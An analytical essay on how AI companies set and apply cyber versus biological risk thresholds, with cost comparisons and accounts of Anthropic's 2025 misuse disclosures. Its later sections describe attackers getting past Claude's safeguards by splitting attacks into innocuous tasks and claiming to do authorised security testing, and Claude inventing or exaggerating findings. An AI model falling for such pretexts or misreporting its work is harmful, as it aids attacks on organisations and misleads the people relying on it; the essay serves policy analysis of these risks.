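Google DeepMind rewrote its framework in September 2025 and defined both critical levels by the additional harm to expect from a model's help. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the same rule-out standard to every field, including cyber. If the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it protects the model as if it had.

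By then, further analysis had convinced Google DeepMind that Deep Think had not reached the critical level for CBRN after all. Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the revised CBRN alert threshold, but the company kept its safeguards. In cyber, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, though it had better tools and more steps. It solved none of 13 new challenges that simulated complete attacks, so the company placed it below the critical level. The company still described its cyber safeguards as a precaution, months before OpenAI treated any model as High in cyber.

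With these safeguards, Google DeepMind aimed to block concrete help with an attack. It still let the model analyse publicly known flaws, discuss secure programming and answer general questions about attack techniques if the answers were easy to find online and no particular target was involved.

It is hard to judge how strong the safeguards were. The commentary *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says that Google DeepMind's report included almost no information about them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic published reasonable outlines and some evidence of robustness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details.

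Google DeepMind therefore only partly fits the pattern. Its most thorough precaution of 2025 was in CBRN, but it had a cyber threshold, acted on a cyber warning first, and had precautionary safeguards in both fields by the end of the year.

### xAI and the filters on Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August. It lists dedicated filters for four kinds of request: biological weapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. For cyber, xAI relied on the model's basic policy of refusing clearly harmful requests. It judged this sufficient because current models were "significantly weaker in end-to-end hacking capabilities than human professionals".

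xAI had once considered treating the two fields alike. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February, includes filters among the safeguards it might use, and mentions both weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism.

xAI compared the fields more openly than OpenAI did. It gave biological weapons priority because they had the greatest potential scale of harm and AI had significantly lowered the barrier to making them. It found topics that helped only attackers far harder to identify in cyber. xAI made this point about its tests, but the same difficulty would affect a filter.

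Severity cannot have been the only consideration, because Grok 4 had no dedicated filter for nuclear weapons. xAI reasoned that governments restrict the relevant information and closely control the materials, so a model would add little.

xAI also used a different kind of evidence in each field. Grok 4 scored 60% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average, and 47% on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, compared with 38.4% for experts. These scores measure knowledge, and xAI cautioned that a high score did not necessarily mean more risk. It added the filters anyway. In cyber, Grok 4 answered 79% of knowledge questions correctly and solved 43% of the Cybench hacking challenges. There, however, xAI based its decision on whether the model could match a professional at a complete attack.

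If xAI had applied its cyber test to biology, it would have asked whether Grok 4 could carry out a biological weapons project from start to finish. The comparison with professionals also leaves out beginners, who could benefit from a model that is worse than a professional but much better than they are. In xAI's favour, outside testers had examined complete cyberattacks, and no equally direct test existed for biological weapons.

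In xAI's own tests, Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of requests it should have refused, even when testers tried to trick it. If those figures were right, refusals alone would have stopped nearly all harmful biology requests too, and the biology filters were a second layer of protection. In the framework it published on the same day, xAI (2025) promised such "redundant layers" for the critical steps of major risk scenarios, but it decided that cyber did not need the second layer.

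The refusals were weaker when Grok 4 worked as an agent, using tools over many steps, which is how hacking was most likely to take place. In a public test of the model as an agent, it complied with 14% of the harmful tasks. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls xAI's claims about refusals "dubious" and notes that xAI did not explain what its filters were or how well they worked.

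xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, still did not include cyber among its examples of filtered requests. In July 2026, the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) listed cyber-specific controls among the filters that xAI may run alongside the model. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% on CyberGym. xAI still maintained that the model's cyber skills were most useful to defenders, but it no longer relied on ordinary refusals alone. On xAI's own set of hacking tasks, Grok 4.5 with safeguards complied with 7.8% of harmful or dual-use requests and refused almost no harmless ones.

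### How six companies defined a dangerous cyber model

Cyber thresholds were common by the start of 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the wording of six member companies' thresholds as of January 2026, and its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) does the same for biology as of May 2025. The table uses the High level for Microsoft and OpenAI, and the lower of Anthropic's two CBRN thresholds.

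| Company | Attacker in cyber | Role of automation in cyber | Target in cyber | Attacker in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, at about undergraduate level | Automates the development and use of attacks on new flaws | Not specified | Non-expert |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Either improves or automates sophisticated attacks | Not specified | Basic scientific or technical background |
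| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Not required | Not specified, but the attack must be high-impact | Someone with few resources |
| Meta | Not specified | Automates a whole break-in, or finding and exploiting critical zero-days | A well-protected company network, or popular and well-secured software | Small groups with low or moderate skill |
| Microsoft | Low to medium skill | Not required | Includes critical infrastructure | Medium skill for a known weapon, expert for a new one |
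| OpenAI | Not specified | Automates whole operations, or finding and exploiting flaws | Reasonably well-defended, for whole operations | Novice with a relevant background |

The table makes the companies look more alike than they were, because it presents Anthropic's wording as a cyber threshold when Anthropic had promised only to keep assessing the ability it described. The other five companies had formal cyber thresholds, so the lack of a threshold cannot explain how the industry in general treated cyber risk.

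A more widespread difference is whether the thresholds describe the attacker. All six biological thresholds specify the skill or resources of the person the model would help, but only Amazon and Microsoft do this in their cyber thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum describes a consensus around two dangers, help for non-experts and attacks that run without human involvement, but its table is better evidence of consensus on the second.

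A model could be very useful to human attackers without meeting Meta's thresholds for automated attacks, and OpenAI's thresholds have the same gap. Meta partly covers this gap with a separate threshold for scams that cause widespread economic damage.

Microsoft used much the same skill scale for cyber and CBRN risks. A model reaches High in cyber if it gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. For a known CBRN weapon, it reaches High if it gives meaningful help to someone of medium skill, and Critical if it gives that help to someone of low skill. On paper, Microsoft was therefore at least as cautious about beginners in cyber as in biology.

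Amazon is harder to classify. Its cyber threshold assumes a more skilled attacker than its biological one, so the model needs to provide less help, but with that help the attacker must be able to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them.

The cyber thresholds mostly don't cover highly skilled groups, including those that work for states. The Forum thought these groups might gain less from AI at first, but acknowledged that they could do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception because it covers well-resourced experts who develop new ways to attack well-defended targets.

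### What the thresholds leave undefined

Most of the thresholds depend on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which the companies rarely define with a number. Hong and colleagues estimated a modest benefit for novices in the laboratory. One company could call that benefit significant and another could disagree, and both would be following their policies.

Google DeepMind's threshold of a tenfold cut in costs was one of the few numerical thresholds for cyber risk. The company dropped it in the September rewrite and replaced it with a test of whether the model gives "sufficient uplift" for additional harm on a severe scale. The new test is closer to what matters, but outsiders cannot check it without the company's own estimates of harm.

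Several cyber thresholds have a further gap because they depend on how well the target is protected. Companies refer to "hardened" systems or "best practice", but the Forum found little agreement on what these terms mean. The standard of protection also changes as software makers fix old flaws and attackers find new ones.

The Forum left open whether to measure uplift per person or in total. A model might help thousands of beginners a little, or help one group carry out an enormous attack. A company that tests only for help with enormous attacks could miss a large increase in ordinary crime.

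There is also no rule for how much evidence is enough. In both documents, the Forum advises companies to weigh several tests together because one result is unlikely to be conclusive, and it acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination would be. The advice is almost word for word the same for biology and cyber, so it does not justify demanding stronger proof in cyber. Vague terms do not explain the difference either, since "significant" is just as undefined in biology, but they did allow a company to act on a suspicion in one field and wait for better evidence in the other without breaking its own policy.

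### Companies with too little on record

Anthropic and OpenAI treated cyber and biological risk differently when test results were inconclusive. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had thresholds for both risks, but the wording does not make clear how they would handle a model that might have crossed one. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) ranks cyber threats with chemical and biological weapons as the most critical risks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* considers attackers of both high and low skill. These policies are evidence that Meta took cyber risk seriously, but not that it would have added safeguards just because a model might have crossed a threshold.

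Even less is known about many other developers. By December 2025, twenty companies had promised to publish safety policies, but METR counted only twelve that had done so. The twelve include Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA. The Future of Life Institute compared developers' testing in July 2025 and found no published biological tests from some of them.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, assessed what models could do in areas including cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. A developer that assesses both kinds of risk may still protect against only one.

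## NotPetya, COVID-19 and the severity of one incident

xAI gave biological weapons priority because they could do the most harm. The same thought is behind a common defence of lighter treatment for cyber, which is that one cyberattack can only do so much damage, while one biological attack could start a pandemic.

Malware can copy itself, but it spreads only to machines it can break into. People can unplug or repair those machines, or wipe them and restore the data from a copy. Attacks on computers also rarely kill anyone directly. A biological virus spreads through human bodies, and the deaths it causes cannot be undone.

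Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent, has made this case in most detail. In War on the Rocks, a security website, he called reversibility a natural limit on the cost of cyber disasters. He contrasted them with Hurricane Ida, which left tens of thousands of separate places to repair, some of them hard to reach through the debris. Others have argued that cyber weapons don't last. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), a survey of past losses, cites the political scientist Max Smeets, who contrasts these weapons' short useful life with 1950s Kalashnikov rifles that still work.

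### NotPetya

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers look to attacks such as NotPetya when they imagine the worst case. NotPetya began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian businesses used for tax accounting.

Once inside a network, NotPetya spread by itself in two ways. The first used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows and had probably come from the US National Security Agency (NSA) before a group of hackers leaked it. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March. In May, the WannaCry ransomware had used the same tool to infect up to 10,000 computers an hour, but as Columbia SIPA (2022) notes, millions of systems still lacked the patch afterwards. The second used Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. NotPetya used these passwords to log in to other computers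 on the network, including patched ones, so one unpatched computer could expose a whole company.

NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), the attackers had designed it so that nobody could decrypt the files, even if victims paid.

The worst of NotPetya was over within about two days. It spread mostly inside networks it had already entered, so it ran out of new machines, and companies disconnected their offices to contain it. A security researcher, Amit Serper, also found that a file with a particular name would stop the malware from encrypting a computer if the file was already there. WannaCry had ended when another researcher registered a web address that acted as an off switch.

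After NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that Maersk had lost almost every copy of the records that control access to its network, and recovered them from a copy in a Ghana office that happened to be offline because of a power cut. Maersk's experience supports the claim that people can reverse the damage from a cyberattack, though its recovery also depended on luck.

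The White House estimated the total cost of NotPetya at $10 billion. Six of the largest corporate victims reported combined losses of about $2.3 billion, including $870 million at the drug company Merck. The rest of the estimate is harder to check. Ukraine had about 80% of the affected systems, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, but The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts the damage there at only $560 million. That was about 0.5% of Ukraine's economy, and some insurance scholars consider a cyber loss significant if it reaches 0.2%. The full $10 billion was about 0.05% of the US economy.

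NotPetya wasn't unusually expensive for a cyber catastrophe. Johansmeyer counted 24 cyber attacks since 1998 that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 prices, and ten of them cost as much as NotPetya or more. Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) puts the total for all such events since 1998 at about $350 billion, adjusted for inflation, compared with $635.8 billion for natural disasters in 2024 alone.

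These totals are rough because Johansmeyer had to rely on public estimates, many from popular articles that listed the worst computer viruses without explaining their figures. For ten of the 24 events, he had only one estimate or several identical ones. He also left out large losses from attacks on a single victim. The record is good enough to show that no known cyberattack has cost nearly as much as a pandemic, but it leaves out most ordinary cybercrime.

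### COVID-19 as a measure

COVID-19 shows how much harm a pandemic can do, but it was not a biological attack. US intelligence agencies judged in 2021 that the virus was not developed as a biological weapon.

The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Excess deaths are those above the number expected in normal years, so they include people who died because hospitals were full. A study in *The Lancet* estimated 18.2 million for the same two years, with a range of 17.1 to 19.6 million. Neither estimate includes deaths after 2021.

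In January 2022, the International Monetary Fund expected the world to lose $13.8 trillion of output by the end of 2024 compared with its pre-pandemic forecasts, up from the $12.5 trillion it had expected a few months earlier. In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated a loss of $16 trillion for the United States alone, because they also put a price on deaths and lasting illness, which made up about half of their total.

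By the International Monetary Fund's figure, COVID-19 cost nearly 1,400 times as much as NotPetya. The gap in deaths is even larger, since nobody has confirmed that NotPetya killed anyone.

### Which cyber incidents would count as severe

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get the most attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

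OpenAI also uses a much lower bar in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from "a single incident". The table compares past events with both bars. The figure for SoBig and MyDoom, two computer worms that spread by email, is calculated from The Loop's statement that each cost more than 0.3% of US output at the time.

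| Event | Estimated loss | Deaths | Meets the lower bar | Meets the bar for severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Synnovis, 2024 | £32.7 million | At least one | No | No |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | None confirmed | Yes | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | None confirmed | Yes | No |
| SoBig, 2003, and MyDoom, 2004 | Over about $35 billion each | None known | Yes | No |
| COVID-19 | $12.5–13.8 trillion | 13–20 million by the end of 2021 | Yes | Yes |

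No past cyber incident clearly meets OpenAI's bar for severe harm. Even in 2003, the worst year on record, all cyber catastrophes together cost just under $120 billion, according to a second article in War on the Rocks. But 22 of Johansmeyer's 24 events cost more than $1 billion, so they would meet the lower bar in OpenAI's other document.

OpenAI tracked cyber risk despite the lack of a precedent, and it warns in its framework that safeguards may be needed against harms that have never happened. Its High cyber threshold also covers a greater volume of existing kinds of attack, which would not necessarily produce a record-breaking incident.

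### Many small attacks

A limit on the damage from one attack does not limit the number of attacks. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic estimated that an attack that a large company has to deal with typically costs it a few million to tens of millions of dollars. It put the direct cost of all cyberattacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. If AI raised that total by 10%, the extra loss would be $10 billion to $100 billion a year, or one to ten times the damage from NotPetya.

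Anthropic gave no source for its range, but a later study found the same one. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates, then made their own by scaling up surveys of victims in Britain and the United States to the whole world and adding spending on security. Their total was about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals and businesses each lose about $200 billion, and the remaining $100 billion is extra spending on defence.

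Lukosiute and colleagues pointed out that a rise of about 20% would add $100 billion a year, enough to reach the damage thresholds some companies use. Attackers could cause that rise by becoming somewhat more efficient at what they already do. But the width of the interval matters, as the table shows. Its last column uses $200 billion, the lowest figure that "hundreds of billions" can literally mean.

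| Current yearly cost | Added by a 10% rise | Rise needed to add $100 billion | Rise needed to add $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 100% | 200% |
| $500 billion | $50 billion | 20% | 40% |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 10% | 20% |

The total also includes individuals' losses, and much of that money goes to fraudsters, who may never hack anything and would not all benefit from a model that finds software flaws. If AI affected only the $200 billion that businesses lose, it would have to raise that by half to add $100 billion. However, the study leaves out lost business, stolen designs and harm to health because they are hard to measure. Lost business was a large part of the cost of NotPetya, so the true yearly total could be well above $500 billion.

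Suppose there are N attacks a year and each costs s on average. The yearly loss is N × s. If a model makes attackers more productive and the number of attacks rises by a fraction g, the extra yearly loss is:

g × N × s

With 20,000 attacks a year at $10 million each, for example, the yearly loss is $200 billion. A 10% rise in the number of attacks adds $20 billion, as much as two more NotPetyas, even though no single attack is any worse. A developer will see this increase if it adds up the year's losses, but not if it only asks how bad one incident could be.

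Measuring harm per incident favours leniency on cyber risk because cyber harm comes from many attacks, nearly all of them far below any threshold for catastrophe. For instance, the 2025 attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer cost the company and its insurers more than £300 million, according to HSToday, which is well below a $1 billion threshold. Whether harm is measured per incident or in total matters much less in biology, where nearly all the feared harm would come from one event.

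Developers have not settled on whether to judge severity by the harm from one incident or the total harm from many. OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not specify that the harm must come from a single incident, though its lower legal threshold does. Anthropic listed a large increase in small attacks among its main concerns for Claude Opus 4, but described ransomware as a "sub-catastrophic" risk in the same document. Lukosiute and colleagues found that safety frameworks typically focus on individual large events. They noted that the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, which lists large-scale sophisticated cyberattacks as a risk, could also be read to cover many smaller attacks.

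Small attacks are hard to count, too. Victims often don't report them, and countries define cybercrime differently, so Lukosiute and colleagues concluded that nobody could use existing data to directly detect a gradual increase caused by AI. This weakens the case for waiting to see harm before adding safeguards. A developer would notice another NotPetya, but could mistake an extra $50 billion in losses spread over thousands of companies for normal variation from year to year.

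The yearly total overstates how close ordinary cybercrime comes to a catastrophe. A hundred losses of $1 billion, spread over the world and over a year, are easier to absorb than one loss of $100 billion. Societies live with many large yearly losses, and firms can insure against frequent, moderate ones in a way that nobody can insure against a pandemic. That isn't a reason to give these losses almost no weight, as a strict per-incident rule does.

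### Failures everywhere at once

Small attacks add up. A single attack may also be able to do more damage than past ones did, because so many organisations depend on the same software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. That was an accident, and the company withdrew the update within hours. An attacker who controlled such an update would try to do lasting damage, as the attackers behind NotPetya did.

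Insurers have paid for several models of what a wider attack might cost.

| Scenario | Year of study | Modelled loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a cloud provider | 2017 | $53 billion on average, up to $121 billion |
| Contagious ransomware | 2019 | Almost $200 billion |
| Blackout in the north-eastern United States | 2015 | $243 billion to over $1 trillion |
| Attack on the global financial system | 2023 | $3.5 trillion over five years |

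Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, produced the cloud model with the analytics firm Cyence (Fortune, 2017). In the ransomware model, an attack called Bashe hits 600,000 businesses in 24 hours (University of Delaware, *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy*). Johansmeyer discusses the other two, Lloyd's blackout and financial scenarios. Both would meet OpenAI's bar for severe harm, while Bashe would fall just short.

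Johansmeyer doubts such extreme predictions because there are so few real events to base them on. Past events give especially little support to the blackout scenario. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) compared several blackouts and judged a cyberattack that cut off tens of millions of people "highly improbable". Lloyd's also has some interest in the public taking these scenarios seriously, because it sells cyber insurance.

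His objection is a good reason to doubt the size of the figures, but a weaker reason to treat the largest past loss as a ceiling, since the same shortage of data makes any ceiling uncertain. Past attacks also depended on people who were few and expensive to train, so their record may be a poor guide to attacks in which models do much of the work.

Cryptography is a more troubling kind of shared weakness. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use today. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*, an article for the news site The Record, that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

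Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to use it. He estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

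On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies are not publishing their methods and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they intended.

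A weakness of this kind counts against the argument that cyber damage is reversible. Every product that relies on the weak method has to replace it, so patching a single program is not enough. An attacker who recorded encrypted messages years ago may be able to read them once the method fails, and restoring a backup does not make a secret private again. Anthropic had made the same point in May 2025 to explain why it tested Claude Opus 4 on cryptography, writing that such flaws could expose previously encrypted data.

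So far, though, the episode has caused no known damage. The companies found the weaknesses first and told the government, and the replacement standards already existed. The episode shows that AI can find a weakness shared by a large part of the internet, but not how much an attack would have cost. The public still doesn't know which methods are affected or how hard the weaknesses are to exploit.

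### Attacks that kill

Cyberattacks kill people mainly by interrupting services. In May 2017, WannaCry locked computers across Britain's National Health Service. In 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and HSToday reports that the attack contributed to at least one patient's death. In the United States, Hannah Neprash and two other health economists estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021.

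These deaths are easy to miss because a patient whose treatment comes too late dies of the illness, and only a statistical comparison shows that the attack contributed. The deaths are also spread over many hospitals, so probably none of these attacks would meet OpenAI's lower threshold of 50 deaths from one incident, even if together they killed more than 50 people.

To kill thousands, an attacker would probably have to disable power, water or medical care over a wide area for days or longer. Nobody has done this. Hospitals have generators and water companies can often switch to manual control, but these backups are meant for short or local emergencies, and many failures at once could overwhelm them. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The forecast comes from an agency that wants organisations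 to spend more on security but also sees intelligence that outsiders do not.

A cyberattack could cause mass death, but only if several defences failed together. A contagious pathogen could do so without such a coincidence, because each infected person can pass it on.

### The biological tail

The main reply to the points that make cyber risk look worse is that a biological catastrophe, even if very unlikely, could be so large that it dominates the comparison. OpenAI expects that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths, "with few available societal safeguards". A pandemic on that scale has already happened, while the trillion-dollar cyber losses exist only in models. COVID-19 killed a small share of the people it infected, and a pathogen that spread as easily but killed a larger share would be much worse.

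A rough calculation shows what the reply requires. If a model raised cybercrime losses by 10%, they would grow by $50 billion a year on the middle estimate. A model would add the same expected loss by raising the yearly probability of a $13.8 trillion pandemic by 0.36 percentage points, or about 1 in 280. If each of the 14.9 million deaths is also counted as a $1 million loss, the required increase falls to about 1 in 570. The 10% and the $1 million are invented, and nobody has measured either probability. But someone who thinks a model might add even one percentage point to the yearly chance of a pandemic should worry more about biology than about cybercrime.

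Past biological attacks by small groups killed very few people, which counts against this view. In 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, sickening 751 people but killing none. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin. Although it had money and trained scientists, there is no evidence that these weapons killed anyone. The cult later killed people with sarin, a chemical weapon. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a specialist at an army laboratory.

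None of these attackers used a disease that spreads easily from person to person, so the record provides little evidence of what would happen if somebody did. It does suggest that getting that far is very hard. Supporters of the biological precaution can answer that most of these attackers were stopped by a lack of skill, and that a capable model might supply it. That is a strong answer, but if AI can make the history of failed biological attacks a bad guide to the future, it can do the same to the history of limited cyberattacks.

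Comparing NotPetya with COVID-19 is misleading because it sets a real attack against a pandemic that nobody is known to have started on purpose. Past cyberattacks have done much more economic damage than biological attacks by small groups, but the worst plausible biological event would be much more severe than the worst plausible cyber event, mostly because of the deaths.

The second comparison is the better guide for a policy about catastrophes, and it justifies acting on a weaker suspicion in biology than in cyber. But a larger biological loss does not make the cyber loss smaller. Under the break-even rule, a developer weighs cyber safeguards against the cyber harm they would prevent. If a model added $50 billion a year to cybercrime and safeguards prevented only a tenth of that, they would save $5 billion a year. Severity can explain why a company with limited staff would build its biological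 protections first, but the company would need another reason to leave cyber without comparable protections once it had the staff. For example, the safeguards might cost more than they save, or attackers might not need the model.

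## The 2025 attacks run with Claude and the argument from existing tools

Hackers had many tools and services to draw on before AI models could write working attacks. Free programs scan networks, crack passwords and exploit known flaws. Criminals rent out ransomware and sell each other stolen logins. Anyone can also download an AI model, strip out its safeguards and run it privately. If attackers can get these elsewhere, one more model adds little to what they can do, and restricting it mostly burdens honest users.

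How strong this argument is depends on how many attackers would switch to something just as good. Let q be the share of blocked attackers who do. Safeguards that would otherwise prevent a share r of the loss then prevent only r × (1 − q) of it, and the break-even probability becomes:

C ÷ (r × (1 − q) × L)

In the earlier invented examples with cheap safeguards, the break-even probability was 20% for the smaller loss and 2% for the larger one. If four out of five blocked attackers can switch to other tools, those figures rise to 100% and 10%. Safeguards against the smaller loss would never be worth more than they cost, even if the model were certain to be dangerous.

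But q counts only attackers who lose nothing by switching. Someone who has to use a slower or less reliable substitute does less harm, so the safeguards still prevent some of the harm.

### Choosing what to compare a model with

Suppose an attack takes 30 days without AI, 10 with existing models and 9 with a new one. The new model saves 21 days compared with having no AI, which measures how much AI as a whole has changed the danger. Releasing it saves attackers only one day compared with the models they already have.

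In early 2025, Google DeepMind measured cyber risk, but not CBRN risk, against existing AI, which was the more lenient comparison. Amazon measured both risks against the same baseline of public research and existing tools such as internet search.

A developer can also compare its model with a competitor's. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks allow this comparison, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic, for example, said in its policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it promised to press the US government to regulate.

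Williams and colleagues doubted that developers could make this judgement reliably. A developer would have to know that the other model was as capable as its own and had weaker safeguards. Anthropic could not even say for certain whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the company's threshold. They also argued that the reasoning would sound odd in another industry, since no aircraft maker could persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

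Lowering safeguards leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about another, less protected model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues thought the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. They made the point about biological weapons and said it applied equally to cyberattacks.

Two biology cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) show that when safeguards block a request, switching to another model can set users back a little or a lot. In one, a platform gave virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services covert access to AI models. Its developer added a feature that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model, so Anthropic's safeguards did little to hinder those users. In the other, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu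 spent weeks working with older, weaker Claude models because classifiers blocked the work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimated that this researcher got much less help as a result.

Developers now also compare their models directly with competitors' models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial to test whether releasing Beam would add to biological risk. Novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Comparing new models with existing ones could also let small increases in risk add up over successive releases.

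### An extortion campaign and a spying campaign

In 2025, Anthropic disclosed two operations that test the argument from existing tools. Its August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

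Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal move through networks during break-ins, collected passwords and sorted the stolen files. It then studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal had given it a file of preferred methods and a false story about authorised security testing, but let it make many of the decisions. Anthropic did not say how many victims paid.

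The second operation was an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic believes was working for the Chinese state. Its targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) in November.

The group built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and getting into the system, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving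 the work.

| | Data extortion | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One criminal | A well-resourced group |
| Targets | At least 17 organisations in a month | About 30 organisations, of which a handful were breached |
| Share of the work automated | No figure given | 80–90% of the tactical work |
| What went wrong | Security software caught early versions of the malware, and Claude suggested new disguises | Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them |
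| Tools | A standard hacking toolkit, a disguised version of an existing program and some new code | Mostly open-source security tools, joined together by custom software |

Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases. After the extortion campaign, it began building a classifier for that kind of activity, and after the espionage campaign it improved its cyber classifiers. These changes came only after attackers had used Claude against real organisations, whereas in biology Anthropic had put classifiers in place before it knew whether the model needed them.

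When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it described two cyber dangers: an increase in ordinary crime by low-level attackers, and elite attackers running many operations at once. Within six months, it had documented a small example of each.

### What outsiders could check

Most public criticism was of the November report. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. The report did not name the victims or include the technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that security teams normally share to help others look for the same intruders.

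Other critics doubted that the attack was as automated as Anthropic claimed. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. The researcher Kevin Beaumont thought the attackers had invented nothing new. Some compared Claude to Metasploit, a free, two-decade-old hacking toolkit that made attackers' work easier but did not transform it. Critics also pointed to the low success rate.

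Anthropic also had to correct the report. It first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The lower rate is still faster than a person could type, but the mistake was in one of the figures Anthropic used as evidence of automation.

These objections are good reasons to treat "80–90%" as one company's estimate. Anthropic sells the model, including to defenders, so it benefits if people believe the model is powerful enough to attack and defend. But it was also admitting that its safeguards had failed, and only Anthropic had the logs. In 2026, it described a Russian espionage group that hijacked hotel wi-fi, and Microsoft had separately published an account of the same method. This gives Anthropic's threat reports some support, but it does not confirm the figures for the 2025 campaign.

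### Free tools and cheaper labour

The critics were right that the attackers relied on familiar methods. Anthropic agreed, and wrote that the espionage group used standard tools and put its own effort into connecting them. But it is hard to judge from the methods alone how many people the attack needed or how many targets those people could handle at once.

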